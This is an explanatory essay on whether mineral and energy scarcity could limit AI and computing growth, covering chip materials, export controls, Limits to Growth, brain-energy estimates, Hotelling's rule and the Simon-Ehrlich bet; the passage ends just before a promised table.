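# Natural-resource competition as a limit on rapid technological advance: minerals, energy and the growth of computing

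## What computers are made of and what powers them

Natural-resource competition is rivalry among states, companies or armed groups over materials and fuels that are too scarce, or too inconveniently located, for everyone to have enough. Historians and economists have long studied how it causes wars and slows growth. It now also affects artificial intelligence, because AI systems run on physical machines. The machines' chips are made of metals and purified minerals, and the largest data centers use as much electricity as a city.

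A shortage of those materials, or a fight over them, might slow or redirect the advance of AI. This matters most for forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Such forecasts usually assume that compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, will keep growing fast for years. If mines, refineries or power stations cannot keep up, the forecast dates are too early. If one government can cut a rival off from a metal or a gas, resources also affect who builds the most capable systems. In *Workshop on the Geopolitics of Critical Minerals and the AI Supply Chain*, Carayannis, Kane and colleagues (2025) record a view from a meeting at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that the rivalry between the United States and China over AI, once centred on research, talent and data, is shifting towards infrastructure,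 energy and minerals.

### From quartz to a running server

Silicon, the main ingredient of a chip, is the second most abundant element in the Earth's crust, but it is hard to purify. *Mineral Requirements of Digital Technologies* (Elliott, Mudd and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British Geological Survey, describes how it is done. Producers heat lumps of quartz with carbon in a furnace (the fine grains of sand would clog it) to make silicon that is about 98.5 per cent pure. Refiners convert this into a gas, distil the gas, and turn it back into solid silicon that is at least 99.9999999 per cent pure. Crystal growers melt that silicon and draw out a single large crystal, which they slice into wafers. Other electronic materials go through similar stages, because very small impurities can ruin a device. For example, 20 parts per million of thallium can short-circuit a gold-plated transistor.

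In the chip plant, machines build transistors and wiring on the wafer layer by layer. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) report in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that this stage takes more than 1,000 steps and uses about 300 chemicals and over 50 types of equipment. The finished chips go onto circuit boards beside memory and power components, the boards go into servers, and the servers go into racks. A data centre holds these racks, along with the cables, transformers, batteries, pumps and fans that supply electricity and remove heat.

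A server is mostly steel by weight. Schön and colleagues cite a breakdown of a standard 15.8-kilogram server that lists about 12 kilograms of iron and its alloys, 1.4 kilograms of aluminium and 1 kilogram of copper. It also lists 10 grams of tungsten, up to 5 grams of rare earths, 1.2 grams of gold and 0.3 grams of tantalum. These figures are rough. Elliott and colleagues report 1.44 grams of tantalum per kilogram of server mainboard, which suggests a higher total, and they warn that manufacturers treat such data as trade secrets. Nobody outside the industry has a full list of parts for AI servers. Schön and colleagues infer from the designs that AI servers contain more copper, aluminium and rare earths than ordinary ones, because denser chips need thicker power conductors and metal plates for liquid cooling.

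### What each material does

| Material | Usual source | Main job in computing | Nearest replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tantalum | Coltan and similar ores | Capacitors; barrier layers around chip wiring | Ceramic, aluminium or niobium capacitors; wiring metals that need no barrier |
| Gallium | Alumina refining | Power converters, optical links | Silicon or silicon carbide in some converters |
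| Germanium | Zinc refining, coal ash | Optical fibre, some semiconductors | Pure-silica fibre, at higher cost |
| Copper | Copper ore | Cables, chip wiring, cooling plates | Aluminium, in thicker conductors |
| Rare earths | Rare-earth ores | Magnets in hard drives, fans and pumps | Weaker magnets; storage without magnets |
| High-purity quartz | A few unusual deposits | Crucibles for molten silicon | Synthetic silica, at higher cost |
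| Helium | Natural gas | Cooling wafers, finding leaks | Recycling; other gases in some steps |

Tantalum often features in arguments about war and electronics. Much of it comes from columbite-tantalite, an ore of tantalum and niobium known in the Central African trade as coltan. Tantalum has two uses in computing, and one would be easier to give up than the other.

One use of tantalum is in capacitors, small components that store charge next to a chip and release it when the chip suddenly needs more power, which keeps the voltage steady. In Argus' *Q&A* (2025), an interview by a commodity-price agency, Philip Lessner, formerly chief technology officer of the capacitor maker Yageo, counted around 25 tantalum capacitors on a card carrying Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. He added that aluminium-polymer capacitors already dominate around the processor itself, and that equipment makers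 worried about conflict in central Africa switch to ceramic or aluminium where they can. Tantalum's advantage is compactness. Apple once replaced 22 ceramic capacitors in a watch with a single tantalum one. *Tantalum* (Friedline, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheet, lists aluminium, ceramics and niobium as substitutes in capacitors, with some loss of performance or a higher cost. Niobium is the other metal in coltan, and USGS (2026) rates its world resources as more than adequate, with most current production in Brazil. A server board has more room than a watch, so AI servers could probably still be built without tantalum capacitors, though with redesign, delays and bulkier boards.

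The other use is inside the chip. Aldana, Nies and Nolan (2024) explain in *Control of Cu morphology on TaN barrier and combined Ru-TaN barrier/liner substrates* that chipmakers have wired their circuits with copper since 1997, but copper that touches silicon diffuses into it under heat and degrades its electrical properties. Chipmakers therefore coat each channel that will hold copper with a barrier such as tantalum nitride, and add a liner that helps the copper form a smooth film instead of clumping into islands. *The Impact of TaS2-Augmented Interconnects on Circuit Performance* (2024) gives a thickness of up to 2 nanometres for each of these two layers. They contain so little metal that its price hardly matters to a chipmaker, but doing without it would mean requalifying a manufacturing process of a thousand steps.

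As wires shrink, the barrier coating takes up space that the copper needs, which gives chipmakers their own reason to look for metals that don't need a coating. *A Transport Framework for Evaluating Nanoscale Interconnect Materials* (2026) compares several metals that can work without a barrier and finds ruthenium and molybdenum the most promising, although their reliability and adhesion need more study. Ruthenium is a by-product of platinum mining, chiefly in South Africa, so chipmakers that switched to it would depend on that mining.

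Gallium and germanium are used mostly outside the processor. Electrons move through gallium compounds more easily than through silicon, so these compounds are well suited to efficient power converters. Some of them also emit light, which silicon does poorly, and can be used in lasers that send data between machines. Germanium oxide is added to the core of optical fibre, where it raises the refractive index of the glass and so keeps the light inside.

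Copper conducts electricity and heat better than any other metal except silver, and it is used in everything from chips to substations. Aluminium can replace it in many cables, but the conductors must be thicker, which is a drawback in a crowded rack and a much bigger one inside a chip. The rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Neodymium is used to make small, very strong magnets, and a little dysprosium keeps those magnets strong when they are hot. Despite their name, rare earths are relatively abundant in the crust, but they are less often concentrated enough to mine than most other mineral commodities (USGS, 2026).

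Chip manufacturing uses up high-purity quartz and helium, which are not components of the finished chip. The crucible that holds molten silicon is made of quartz, and a little of its wall dissolves into the melt, so any impurity in the quartz can end up in the crystal. Few natural quartz deposits are pure enough. Helium flows behind wafers during etching to carry off heat, and engineers use it to find leaks in vacuum equipment. It reacts with almost nothing and conducts heat better than any other unreactive gas, though hydrogen, which is flammable, conducts heat better.

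### Where oil comes in

Oil generates very little of the electricity that data centres use. Gas, coal, nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants supply nearly all of it. Data centres use oil on site as a reserve fuel. Elliott and colleagues note that most keep diesel generators for power cuts, with batteries to cover the minutes before the generators reach full load.

The indirect links are stronger. Diesel powers the trucks and excavators at most large mines, and heavy fuel oil powers the ships that carry ore, metal and finished servers. Oil and gas processors also recover sulphur, which chemical plants turn into the sulphuric acid that some copper mines use to leach metal from ore. Producers separate helium from natural gas, and those in the Persian Gulf ship both through the same strait as the region's crude oil. A war that closes an oil route can therefore disrupt a chip plant's helium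 supply or a power station's gas supply, even if neither facility burns oil.

### How much there is, and how much anyone can get

Governments call a mineral critical when they judge that it is essential to the economy and that its supply is at risk of failing. A critical mineral need not be rare. Britain counts silicon as critical although it is abundant. Lists differ between countries and change with politics, and some participants at the Princeton workshop doubted whether scholars should rely on them at all.

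A mineral's resources are all of it that is known or thought to exist in a form that someone might one day extract. Its reserves are the part of known deposits that miners could extract profitably with present technology and prices. The United States has about 55,000 tonnes of tantalum resources in identified deposits, yet Friedline puts American reserves at zero and judges most of those deposits uneconomic at 2025 prices. According to Argus' *Ta prices surge on capacitor demand, tight supply* (2026), the price of tantalum ore rose 43 per cent between the start of 2026 and 19 February, on demand from AI and after a landslide at a Congolese mine. If such a price lasted, some resources could become reserves without any new discovery. Dividing today's reserves by today's consumption therefore does not show when a mineral will run out.

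Some materials used in computing are by-products, which producers obtain only while making something else. Gallium comes from alumina production, germanium from zinc production and helium from natural gas production. Nobody opens a bauxite mine for its gallium, so a higher gallium price does little to increase the amount of bauxite that miners dig. The ability to process bauxite also matters more than the location of the reserves. Guinea has far larger gallium reserves than China but generally exports its bauxite raw, while China, with its huge alumina industry, makes nearly all the world's low-purity gallium.

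By-product supply can still grow, because much of the material goes to waste. Elliott and colleagues cite an estimate that refiners outside China and Russia recover only 12 per cent of the germanium in their zinc concentrates and residues. Germanium output could grow a good deal before zinc production limited it, but this would require installing recovery equipment, and zinc refiners may object because extracting germanium can reduce the yield of zinc.

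### Depletion, expansion lag and denial

People say that a material is "running out" when they may mean any of three quite different things.

Depletion is scarcity that occurs because the cheaply extracted stock is running out. Gold, which coats the connectors in servers, is a mild case. Schön and colleagues attribute gold mining's high emissions partly to declining ore grades, because mines must dig and crush more rock for each gram of gold when the ore is poorer. Declining grades are mixed evidence of depletion, though, since grades also fall when better methods make poor ore worth mining.

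Expansion lag is scarcity that arises when mines, refineries or power plants take longer to build than demand takes to grow. Hafnium, which forms an insulating layer in modern transistors, is a good example. Elliott and colleagues cite reserves of about a million tonnes and a forecast demand of some 180 tonnes in 2030. At that rate, reserves would last thousands of years. But they also report that refiners extract less than 1 per cent of the hafnium in zirconium ore. The capacity to separate the two metals could run short, though it is already growing. France's leading producer planned to expand from 30 to 45 tonnes a year during 2026.

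Denial is scarcity that occurs when a war, blockade or export ban keeps existing supply from buyers. China placed export controls on gallium and germanium in 2023. There was no less gallium in the world than before, but Elliott and colleagues, drawing partly on an interview, describe the effects on companies elsewhere: shipments to Britain arrived late, buyers turned to non-Chinese suppliers, lead times lengthened, and firms that had bought materials just in time began to consider holding larger stocks.

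Depletion, denial and expansion lag have different remedies and timescales. Rising costs give decades of warning before depletion. Denial can begin overnight and end just as quickly, but if it lasts, it turns into expansion lag, because the buyers who were cut off have to build their own refineries. In the British Geological Survey's *Demand for data centres presents challenges and opportunities* (2026), the geologist Holly Elliott says that "the Earth is not short of minerals", and that supply eventually catches up with demand, though for minerals this can take decades. If a forecast puts superintelligence a few years away, a delay of decades would matter as much as a permanent limit, unless the industry found a way round it.

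There are roughly four views on whether resources will hold AI back. One is that the planet's stocks are finite, so growth that needs ever more of them must stop. Many economists answer that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices lead to new mines, substitutes and inventions. A more radical view is that advanced AI would increase the supply by finding deposits, designing materials and running robots that build more robots and factories. The last view is that control of chokepoints (suppliers, countries or routes that buyers cannot quickly replace) is what matters, rather than the global total.

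## The view that finite resources will halt rapid growth

In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that an unchecked population doubles every generation or so, while the food supply grows by at most a fixed amount in the same period. He reasoned that population must therefore overtake food, however much land there is at the start, and that hunger, disease or fewer births then reduce it. Harvests later grew much faster than Malthus expected. His successors apply the argument to minerals, where it looks stronger because ore, unlike crops, is not replenished each year.

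The best-known successor is *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), a study by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an international association of scientists, officials and business people. Its opening chapter lists five quantities that were growing exponentially, meaning by a roughly steady percentage a year: population, food production, industrialisation, pollution and the use of non-renewable resources. The team concluded that the planet probably could not support such growth much beyond 2100, even with advanced technology.

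Turner's *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008) points out that *The Limits to Growth* did not predict a collapse before 2000, although many people remember it as having done so. Its team did not expect minerals to run out completely either. They wrote that most important minerals would be "extremely costly 100 years from now", and in their model high cost is enough to stop growth.

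### How World3 produces a collapse

The model, World3, is a set of equations that a computer solves step by step for the years 1900 to 2100. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, describe two feedback loops that drive growth in the model. In the first, more people have more children, who become parents 15 to 30 years later. In the second, more industrial capital produces more output, part of which industry invests in more capital. Farmland and a stock of non-renewable resources limit both loops.

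As the resource stock shrinks, industry in the model has to use a rising share of its capital to obtain each additional tonne. That leaves less to replace worn-out machines, so industrial output falls. Farms then receive less investment, food production drops, and the death rate rises. Because people and factories respond with long delays, the population keeps growing after the output that supports it has peaked.

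The Limits to Growth (1972) presents 12 scenarios. In the "standard run", or "business as usual", resource depletion causes the collapse. With the resource stock doubled, growth lasts longer and pollution causes the collapse. With very broad use of new technology, the decline comes only near 2100. The one scenario without overshoot is a "stabilized world", in which population and industrial output level off. The strongest part of the case is that if growth continues after one limit is removed, it eventually reaches another. This argument doesn't depend on any estimate of how much copper there is.

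Economists objected from the start. William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that the model was "measurement without data", and others said it left out how high prices push people to find alternatives.

Later researchers have compared the scenarios with what happened. Turner found that the standard run best fitted the data for 1970 to 2000, and he found the same in 2012. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) used a newer version of the model and found the closest match with the doubled-resources and technology scenarios. Nebel and colleagues used a program to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight data series, most of them 50 years long. This reduced the average error by 18 per cent compared with business as usual. The adjusted model still predicts a collapse from resource depletion, some time between 2024 and 2030.

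These retests are weaker evidence than they seem. The scenarios look much alike while everything is growing, so a good fit to the growth years does little to show what comes next. Nebel and colleagues report an error of 0.332 for business as usual and 0.347 for the doubled-resources scenario, which is hardly a difference. Nobody can observe the crucial variable, the remaining stock of resources, so the study used fossil-fuel consumption in its place and compared only its yearly rate of change. Metals therefore played no part in the fit. The adjusted model fits the fossil-fuel series slightly worse than the old one does. The program also set the labour-force participation rate at 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age.

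Nebel and colleagues' estimate of the resource stock also depended on the search's starting value. The estimate barely changed when the search started from the standard value, but starting from double that value produced an estimate between the two and a slightly better fit. They warn against relying on the timing of the peak and regard the model's equations as valid only up to the turning point. World3 is useful for showing how growth, limits and delays can combine to produce a crash, but not for determining whether metal scarcity is close to causing one.

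### How long a fixed stock lasts

The arithmetic behind the depletion argument needs no computer model. Suppose that S is the stock of a mineral, C is the amount people use per year now, and use grows continuously at a rate g. After t years, yearly use is C·e^(gt). Adding up all the use from now until year T gives

(C/g)(e^(gT) − 1).

The stock runs out when this total equals S. Solving for T gives

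T = (1/g) ln(1 + gS/C).

The ratio S/C is the number of years the stock would last if use stayed constant. Growth shortens that time drastically, and it also makes extra stock less valuable:

| Growth in use | 50 years of stock at present use | 100 years of stock | 500 years of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
| 5% a year | 25 years | 36 years | 65 years |
| 25% a year | 10 years | 13 years | 19 years |

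If use of a resource grows by 25 per cent a year, doubling the stock adds less than three years of supply, because use also doubles in that time. Hafnium reserves would last thousands of years at the rate of use forecast for 2030, but only 29 years if use then grew by 25 per cent a year. Anyone who expects explosive growth in physical production to last for decades has to address this calculation, and a large geological estimate does little to resolve the problem.

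But the formula uses the growth rate of the material's total use, which can be far lower than that of AI. Suppose that AI accounts for 1 per cent of a metal's use and grows at 25 per cent a year, while all other use stays flat. A 50-year stock then lasts about 26 years instead of 10. By then, AI alone would use six times as much of the metal each year as the whole world does today. The argument also assumes that each unit of computing will keep needing the same amount of metal, although chipmakers have a strong incentive to reduce that amount.

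### Why S is not fixed

The weakest premise is that S is a known, fixed quantity. The 1972 book used the same formula to calculate how long reserves would last, and its results can now be compared with history. *The Limits to Growth* gave these figures, in years:

| Resource | Assumed growth in use | At constant use | With growth | With growth and five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 |
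| Lead | 2.0% | 26 | 21 | 64 |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Iron | 1.8% | 240 | 93 | 173 |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 |

On these figures, gold would have run out by about 2001 and oil by about 2022, even with five times the reserves known in 1972. Both industries are still producing. At their 1972 rates of production, gold miners would by now have extracted nearly five times the gold reserves in the table, and oil companies 1.7 times the oil reserves. Part of the error for oil was the assumed growth rate, since consumption grew much more slowly after the price shocks of the 1970s. For gold, the reserves figure was far below what miners would eventually extract.

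An estimate of future mineral supply based on proven reserves tends to be too low, because exploration costs money and a company has little reason to prove reserves that it won't touch for 50 years. As miners use up known reserves, they explore further and improve their methods, which adds new ones. The economist Julian Simon relied on this kind of response when he won a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper during the 1980s.

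Reserve revisions have discredited the book's dates but not the formula. With 25 per cent annual growth, a tenfold error in S moves the date by only nine years. But to use up in 10 years a stock that would last 50 at current output, mines would have to raise yearly output more than 13-fold. Using up a 500-year stock in 19 years would take about a 126-fold increase. Few mining industries could expand that fast, so delays in expanding production would limit rapid growth long before the stock ran out.

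### Hoyle's single chance

The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964) that if civilisation collapsed after using up the easily reached coal and ore, no species, however competent, could climb back from primitive conditions to high technology. Early industry ran on deposits that people could reach with simple tools, and it then built the machines that reach deeper and poorer ones. Survivors of a collapse would have the simple tools again but not the easy deposits. Hoyle called the climb "a one-shot affair" and thought the same would hold on any other planet.

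Hoyle's argument gives no reason to expect AI to slow down while industrial society is intact, but it affects how serious a collapse would be. If he was right, a war or pandemic that destroyed industry would end the prospect of superintelligence on Earth, whereas if he was wrong, the collapse might delay superintelligence by a few centuries.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in *The Precipice* (2020) that people who worry about the loss of easily mined deposits overlook what a fallen civilisation would leave behind. Some large open-pit mines still hold plenty of coal, and cities contain huge amounts of metal already mined and refined. This argument works well for iron, copper and aluminium, because melting scrap takes much less energy than smelting ore. It is weaker for the minor metals in electronics, such as the trace of tantalum spread over many tiny parts in a server, so survivors could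 build railways from the ruins much more easily than a chip plant.

Fuel is the harder problem. William MacAskill, another philosopher, is fairly optimistic about recovery, except in a world that has burned all its fossil fuels. Clover (2022), reviewing his book *What We Owe the Future*, notes that he defends decarbonisation partly because it would leave easily reached fuel for a second industrial revolution. MacAskill (2022) also recommends an essay by the science writer Lewis Dartnell, who concludes that rebuilding industry without fossil fuels would be difficult.

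Charcoal could replace coal in smelting, as it already does in parts of Brazil's iron industry, but producing it takes large areas of forest. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the idea as hopeful but leaves open whether it would work. Renewable power has improved the odds of recovery since Hoyle's time. Hoyle (1977) believed that the technology to collect solar, wind or wave power on a large enough scale did not exist, and that only nuclear fission could meet the need. Survivors today would inherit dams, wind turbines and enough copper to make new generators. New solar panels would be much harder to make because they need highly purified silicon.

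So Hoyle's "no species" claim is too strong. He was probably right that a second climb would be slower, but no one has evidence on how much slower.

### The power needs of a superintelligence

A more recent version of the finite-resources view concerns electricity. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argued that the human brain is so much more efficient than silicon chips that a machine superior to it would need more power than any country can generate. They put this into an equation:

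power needed = power of one brain × f × G × s

Here f is how many times more energy chips need than a brain to do the same computing, G is the number of brains the machine has to match, and s is the factor by which it has to exceed them. Stiefel and Coggan put the brain's power use at 12 watts and f at 27 trillion. They set s at 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's. To outdo one person, the machine would need about 970 terawatts (trillions of watts), or about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. To outdo all 8 billion people together, it would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, or about 2 per cent of the Sun's output.

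The result depends almost entirely on f, which came from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Its supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Stiefel and Coggan scaled this up to the 100 billion neurons of a human brain and got 7.7 × 10¹³ joules for one second of thought, compared with 12 joules for a real brain. The ratio of those two numbers is about 6.5 trillion, a quarter of the value they used in the equation. Even with this error corrected, the simulation would need an impossible amount of power.

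A much bigger problem with the number is Stiefel and Coggan's assumption that a machine as intelligent as a brain must do an equivalent amount of computing. They compare this to pulling a cart, which takes the same work whether an ox or a car does it. They accept that a machine need not copy every biological detail, but allow for a saving of only about 1,000-fold. However, the Blue Brain computer spent its energy calculating the electrical and chemical behaviour of cells, and nobody has shown that thinking requires all of that calculation. Similarly, a computer simulating the physics of every transistor in a pocket calculator would use far more energy than the calculator itself.

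The physicist Lawrence Krauss raised this objection in 2015, claiming that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts and that chips would take about 120 years to catch up with the brain. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, replied that people can get any answer they like by assuming a number of operations per second for the brain and an energy use for each operation. Two standard models of a neuron differ by a factor of about 100 in the arithmetic they need. A computer can also sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. Sandberg calculated that the thermodynamic minimum power needed to discard the information that a brain's neurons discard is around a ten-billionth of a watt. Physics therefore permits machines far more efficient than either chips or brains, and the huge figures are extrapolations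 from one kind of simulation.

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computing power is needed to do what a brain does. He judged that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at under 10 per cent, though he stressed that the neuroscience is far from settled. Stiefel and Coggan's figures imply about 4 × 10²³ for a simulation running at natural speed, which is about 400 times the higher of Carlsmith's two figures.

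Since 2023 it has become possible to compare the energy people and machines use on actual work. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) divides the brain's 20 watts by a normal speaking rate to get about 6 joules per word. Language models on ordinary AI chips used less than that, provided that each chip served many users at once. However, training a fairly small model, with 10 billion parameters, took about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) gives a figure of 150 watt-hours for one job delegated to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself. A 20-watt brain uses that much in seven and a half hours, so the two would be about even on a job that takes a programmer a full day. The agent figure is rough, since it comes from one analyst's logs and excludes training. The plausible range is 60 to 290 watt-hours, but that uncertainty is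 very small compared with the supposed gap of 27 trillion.

The total power draw of AI chips is just as hard to reconcile with the 2023 estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts at full power, including cooling and other overheads. Stiefel and Coggan's lower figure, for a machine that outdoes one person, is about 32,000 times that. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) cite the 2023 estimate again in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, mainly as a reason to design chips that work more like brains, and mention that the Blue Brain Project has since disbanded.

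A weaker version of the argument, that electricity could limit how many highly capable systems run at once, is still plausible. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second on about 700 watts. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, one such chip could do the work of a brain, and f is about 60. Stiefel and Coggan's equation then gives about 2 kilowatts for a machine that outdoes one person, which is less than an electric kettle uses. For a machine that outdoes all 8 billion people at once, it gives about 17 terawatts, or 14 times the generating capacity of the United States. But very few problems would need a machine to replace every human brain at once, and chips keep becoming more efficient. These numbers give little reason to think that a lack of electricity would prevent even one highly capable system from running.

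## The view that prices, substitutes and invention overcome scarcity

Most economists accept how depletion is calculated but doubt the figures used in the calculation. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and the higher price changes how much miners can profitably extract, how much of it each product contains and whether buyers use it at all.

Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse made the classic case in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963). They measured how much labour and capital Americans had needed since about 1870 to produce a unit of each raw material, and found that the amount had fallen for minerals and farm products but not for timber. Barnett added later and foreign data in *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979), a conference volume, and again found no sign of growing scarcity except possibly in timber. However, his measure can miss approaching depletion, because better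 machines could keep lowering the labour and capital needed per tonne until a deposit was almost empty.

Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that human ingenuity is the ultimate resource and that shortages prompt people to use it. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, goes further in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*. He concludes that "there are no natural resources", only products of knowledge, because ore is useless to people who cannot smelt it. He also lists failed predictions of scarcity. In 1909 the US Geological Survey expected American oil output to reach zero by about 1935, and in 1924 the geologist Ira Joralemon predicted that the world's copper would last barely 20 years.

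These failures are good evidence against forecasting from reserves, but weaker evidence about other kinds of shortage. Crawford tells his readers to be equally sceptical of the warning that chipmaking depends on very pure quartz from a single American town. But that warning is about a flood or fire closing the mines for months, and a century of cheaper extraction is not evidence against that risk.

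### What happens when a price rises

When demand for a metal exceeds what mines produce, the price rises until some buyers give up, starting with those who value it least. Scrap becomes worth collecting, and manufacturers look for ways to use less. These responses can begin within weeks. Mining companies also work poorer ore, reopen old pits and pay for exploration, but new mines take years to open. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of AI supply chains, cites a wait of a decade or more from discovery to first production, including four to five years for construction. Persistently high prices also reward anyone who can redesign a product around another material or find a cheaper way to extract the original one.

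Copper illustrates this view. As miners used up the richest ores, the copper content of the ore they mined fell from 12 per cent or more in the eighteenth century to under 1 per cent by the end of the twentieth. Producing a tonne of copper now takes 16 times as much rock as in 1900. Crawford writes that the price still stayed mostly flat because miners also became about 16 times more efficient. The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes the fall in copper's price during the 1980s to a new extraction method.

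Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change and Endogenous Growth*, model an economy in which ore gets poorer while extraction methods improve. They assume that each step down in ore grade opens up more metal than the last. In the model, mining firms pay for research that turns the poorer deposits into reserves. As long as research keeps making poorer ore usable, the stock of metal is in effect unlimited.

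Buyers cut their use of a material much more readily than they abandon it. Akimitsu reports that manufacturers use nearly 30 per cent less rare earth per unit than in 2010, but mostly in the same kinds of product. Copper users have not switched to aluminium, although the industry long assumed they would once copper cost three times as much. Copper has cost more than three and a half times as much for most of the past five years. Cobalt is the main exception. Cobalt-free batteries grew from about 10 per cent of the electric-car market in 2020 to more than 55 per cent in 2025.

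### Hotelling's rule

A mine owner can sell a tonne this year or leave it in the ground. In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out what this choice implies for prices. Let p be the price of a tonne, c the cost of extracting it and r the interest rate. An owner who sells now earns p − c and can invest it. If waiting a year would pay more than that, owners hold metal back, and today's price rises. If waiting would pay less, they sell at once, and today's price falls. The market settles where owners have no reason to prefer either:

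p(next year) − c(next year) = (1 + r) × [p(now) − c(now)].

The margin over extraction cost therefore grows at the rate of interest. Suppose a metal sells for $100 a tonne and costs $60 to extract, and that interest is 5 per cent. The $40 margin becomes about $65 after ten years. If the extraction cost hasn't changed, the price is then about $125. If better machinery has halved the cost, the price is about $95, lower than at the start. But after 50 years the margin is about $459, so the price would be far above $100 even if extraction cost nothing.

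The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie once lost money on a crude version of this reasoning. Crawford recounts that Carnegie and a partner, sure that America's oil would soon run out, dug a pool to hold 100,000 barrels until the price reached ten dollars a barrel. Thousands of barrels drained away before they gave up.

Metal prices have not risen as the rule suggests. At 3 per cent interest, a margin would have grown about 35-fold between 1900 and 2020. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) charts five metals and finds that, after inflation, they cost about the same now as in 1900, with chromium a possible exception. Miners now produce 40 times as much copper a year as they did in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel. Research on many more minerals, going back to 1840, also finds almost no trend in prices.

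The flat price record does not strictly refute Hotelling's rule, which concerns mining companies' margins, seldom disclosed, rather than prices. It does suggest that the part of the price due to future scarcity has been small, or that new discoveries kept pushing it back down. In either case, mine owners have not acted as if their ore would soon become much more valuable. Prices may not stay flat. Copper averaged about $6,175 a tonne in 2020 and $13,070 in the first half of 2026, not adjusted for inflation, although earlier booms of that size ended in long declines.

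### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The two sides put a notional $200 on each metal. Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of the basket was higher in September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price was lower.

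All five metals had become cheaper. Tin and tungsten had fallen by more than 60 per cent and copper by about 20, while nickel and chromium had fallen only slightly. Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07, about 58 per cent of the original $1,000. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* gives the average fall as 36 per cent. The two figures agree if the cheque was in 1990 dollars, because after inflation the original $1,000 was equivalent to nearly $1,600 by then.

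Simon was partly lucky. The new method of extracting copper was the kind of invention he had in mind, but tin fell largely because an international scheme that had propped up its price collapsed in 1985. If the bet had ended a year earlier, nickel and chromium would have been above their 1980 prices.

Several researchers have since examined who would have won the bet in other years. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 possible ten-year bets between 1900 and 2008, and 59.5 per cent of the 84 possible 25-year bets. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the wager as an investment and concluded that, with a carefully built portfolio, Ehrlich's side should win more often than not. Our World in Data examined each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that Ehrlich would have won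 about half the time.

Ehrlich's majority is less impressive than it sounds because the 99 bets overlap heavily, covering only about ten independent decades, and the data stop at the top of a boom. The basket also favours him. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, $400 split equally between them becomes $500, even though the two changes cancel out in the long run. His average gain in Kiel and colleagues' ten-year bets was 12.8 per cent, or about 1.2 per cent a year, far too slow a rise to stop growth. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* extends the price data to 2024, when only copper and chromium cost more in real terms than in 1980. Compared with 1900, however, only copper and nickel were cheaper.

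Ehrlich thought the bet proved nothing. Donella Meadows, of *The Limits to Growth*, reported that he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and, partway down, remarks how well things are going. One answer, from Hotelling's reasoning, is that mine owners who expected a shortage would hold back metal to sell during it, which would raise prices years in advance. This works only if the owners foresee the shortage and care about profits decades away. Still, prices stayed nearly flat over a century in which output grew many times over, and this is better evidence for Simon than the ten-year bet he won.

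### How an economy can outgrow a finite input

*The Limits to Growth* prompted economists to ask what happens to living standards when the flow of an exhaustible resource has to shrink towards zero. Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta with Geoffrey Heal all published answers in 1974. In *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources* (1974), Stiglitz named three forces that could make up for the loss: technical progress, the use of capital in place of the resource, and returns to scale, which let a larger economy get more from each unit of input.

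How far capital can replace the resource depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to resource when the resource's relative price rises by 1 per cent. Groth (2007), in *A New-Growth Perspective on Non-Renewable Resources*, sets out the standard model. Output Y comes from capital K, labour L and a yearly flow of the resource R:

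Y = (αK^ψ + βL^ψ + γR^ψ)^(1/ψ), where σ = 1/(1 − ψ).

The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The table shows the formula's results for a resource that starts at 5 per cent of costs, if its supply shrinks while capital and labour stay the same.

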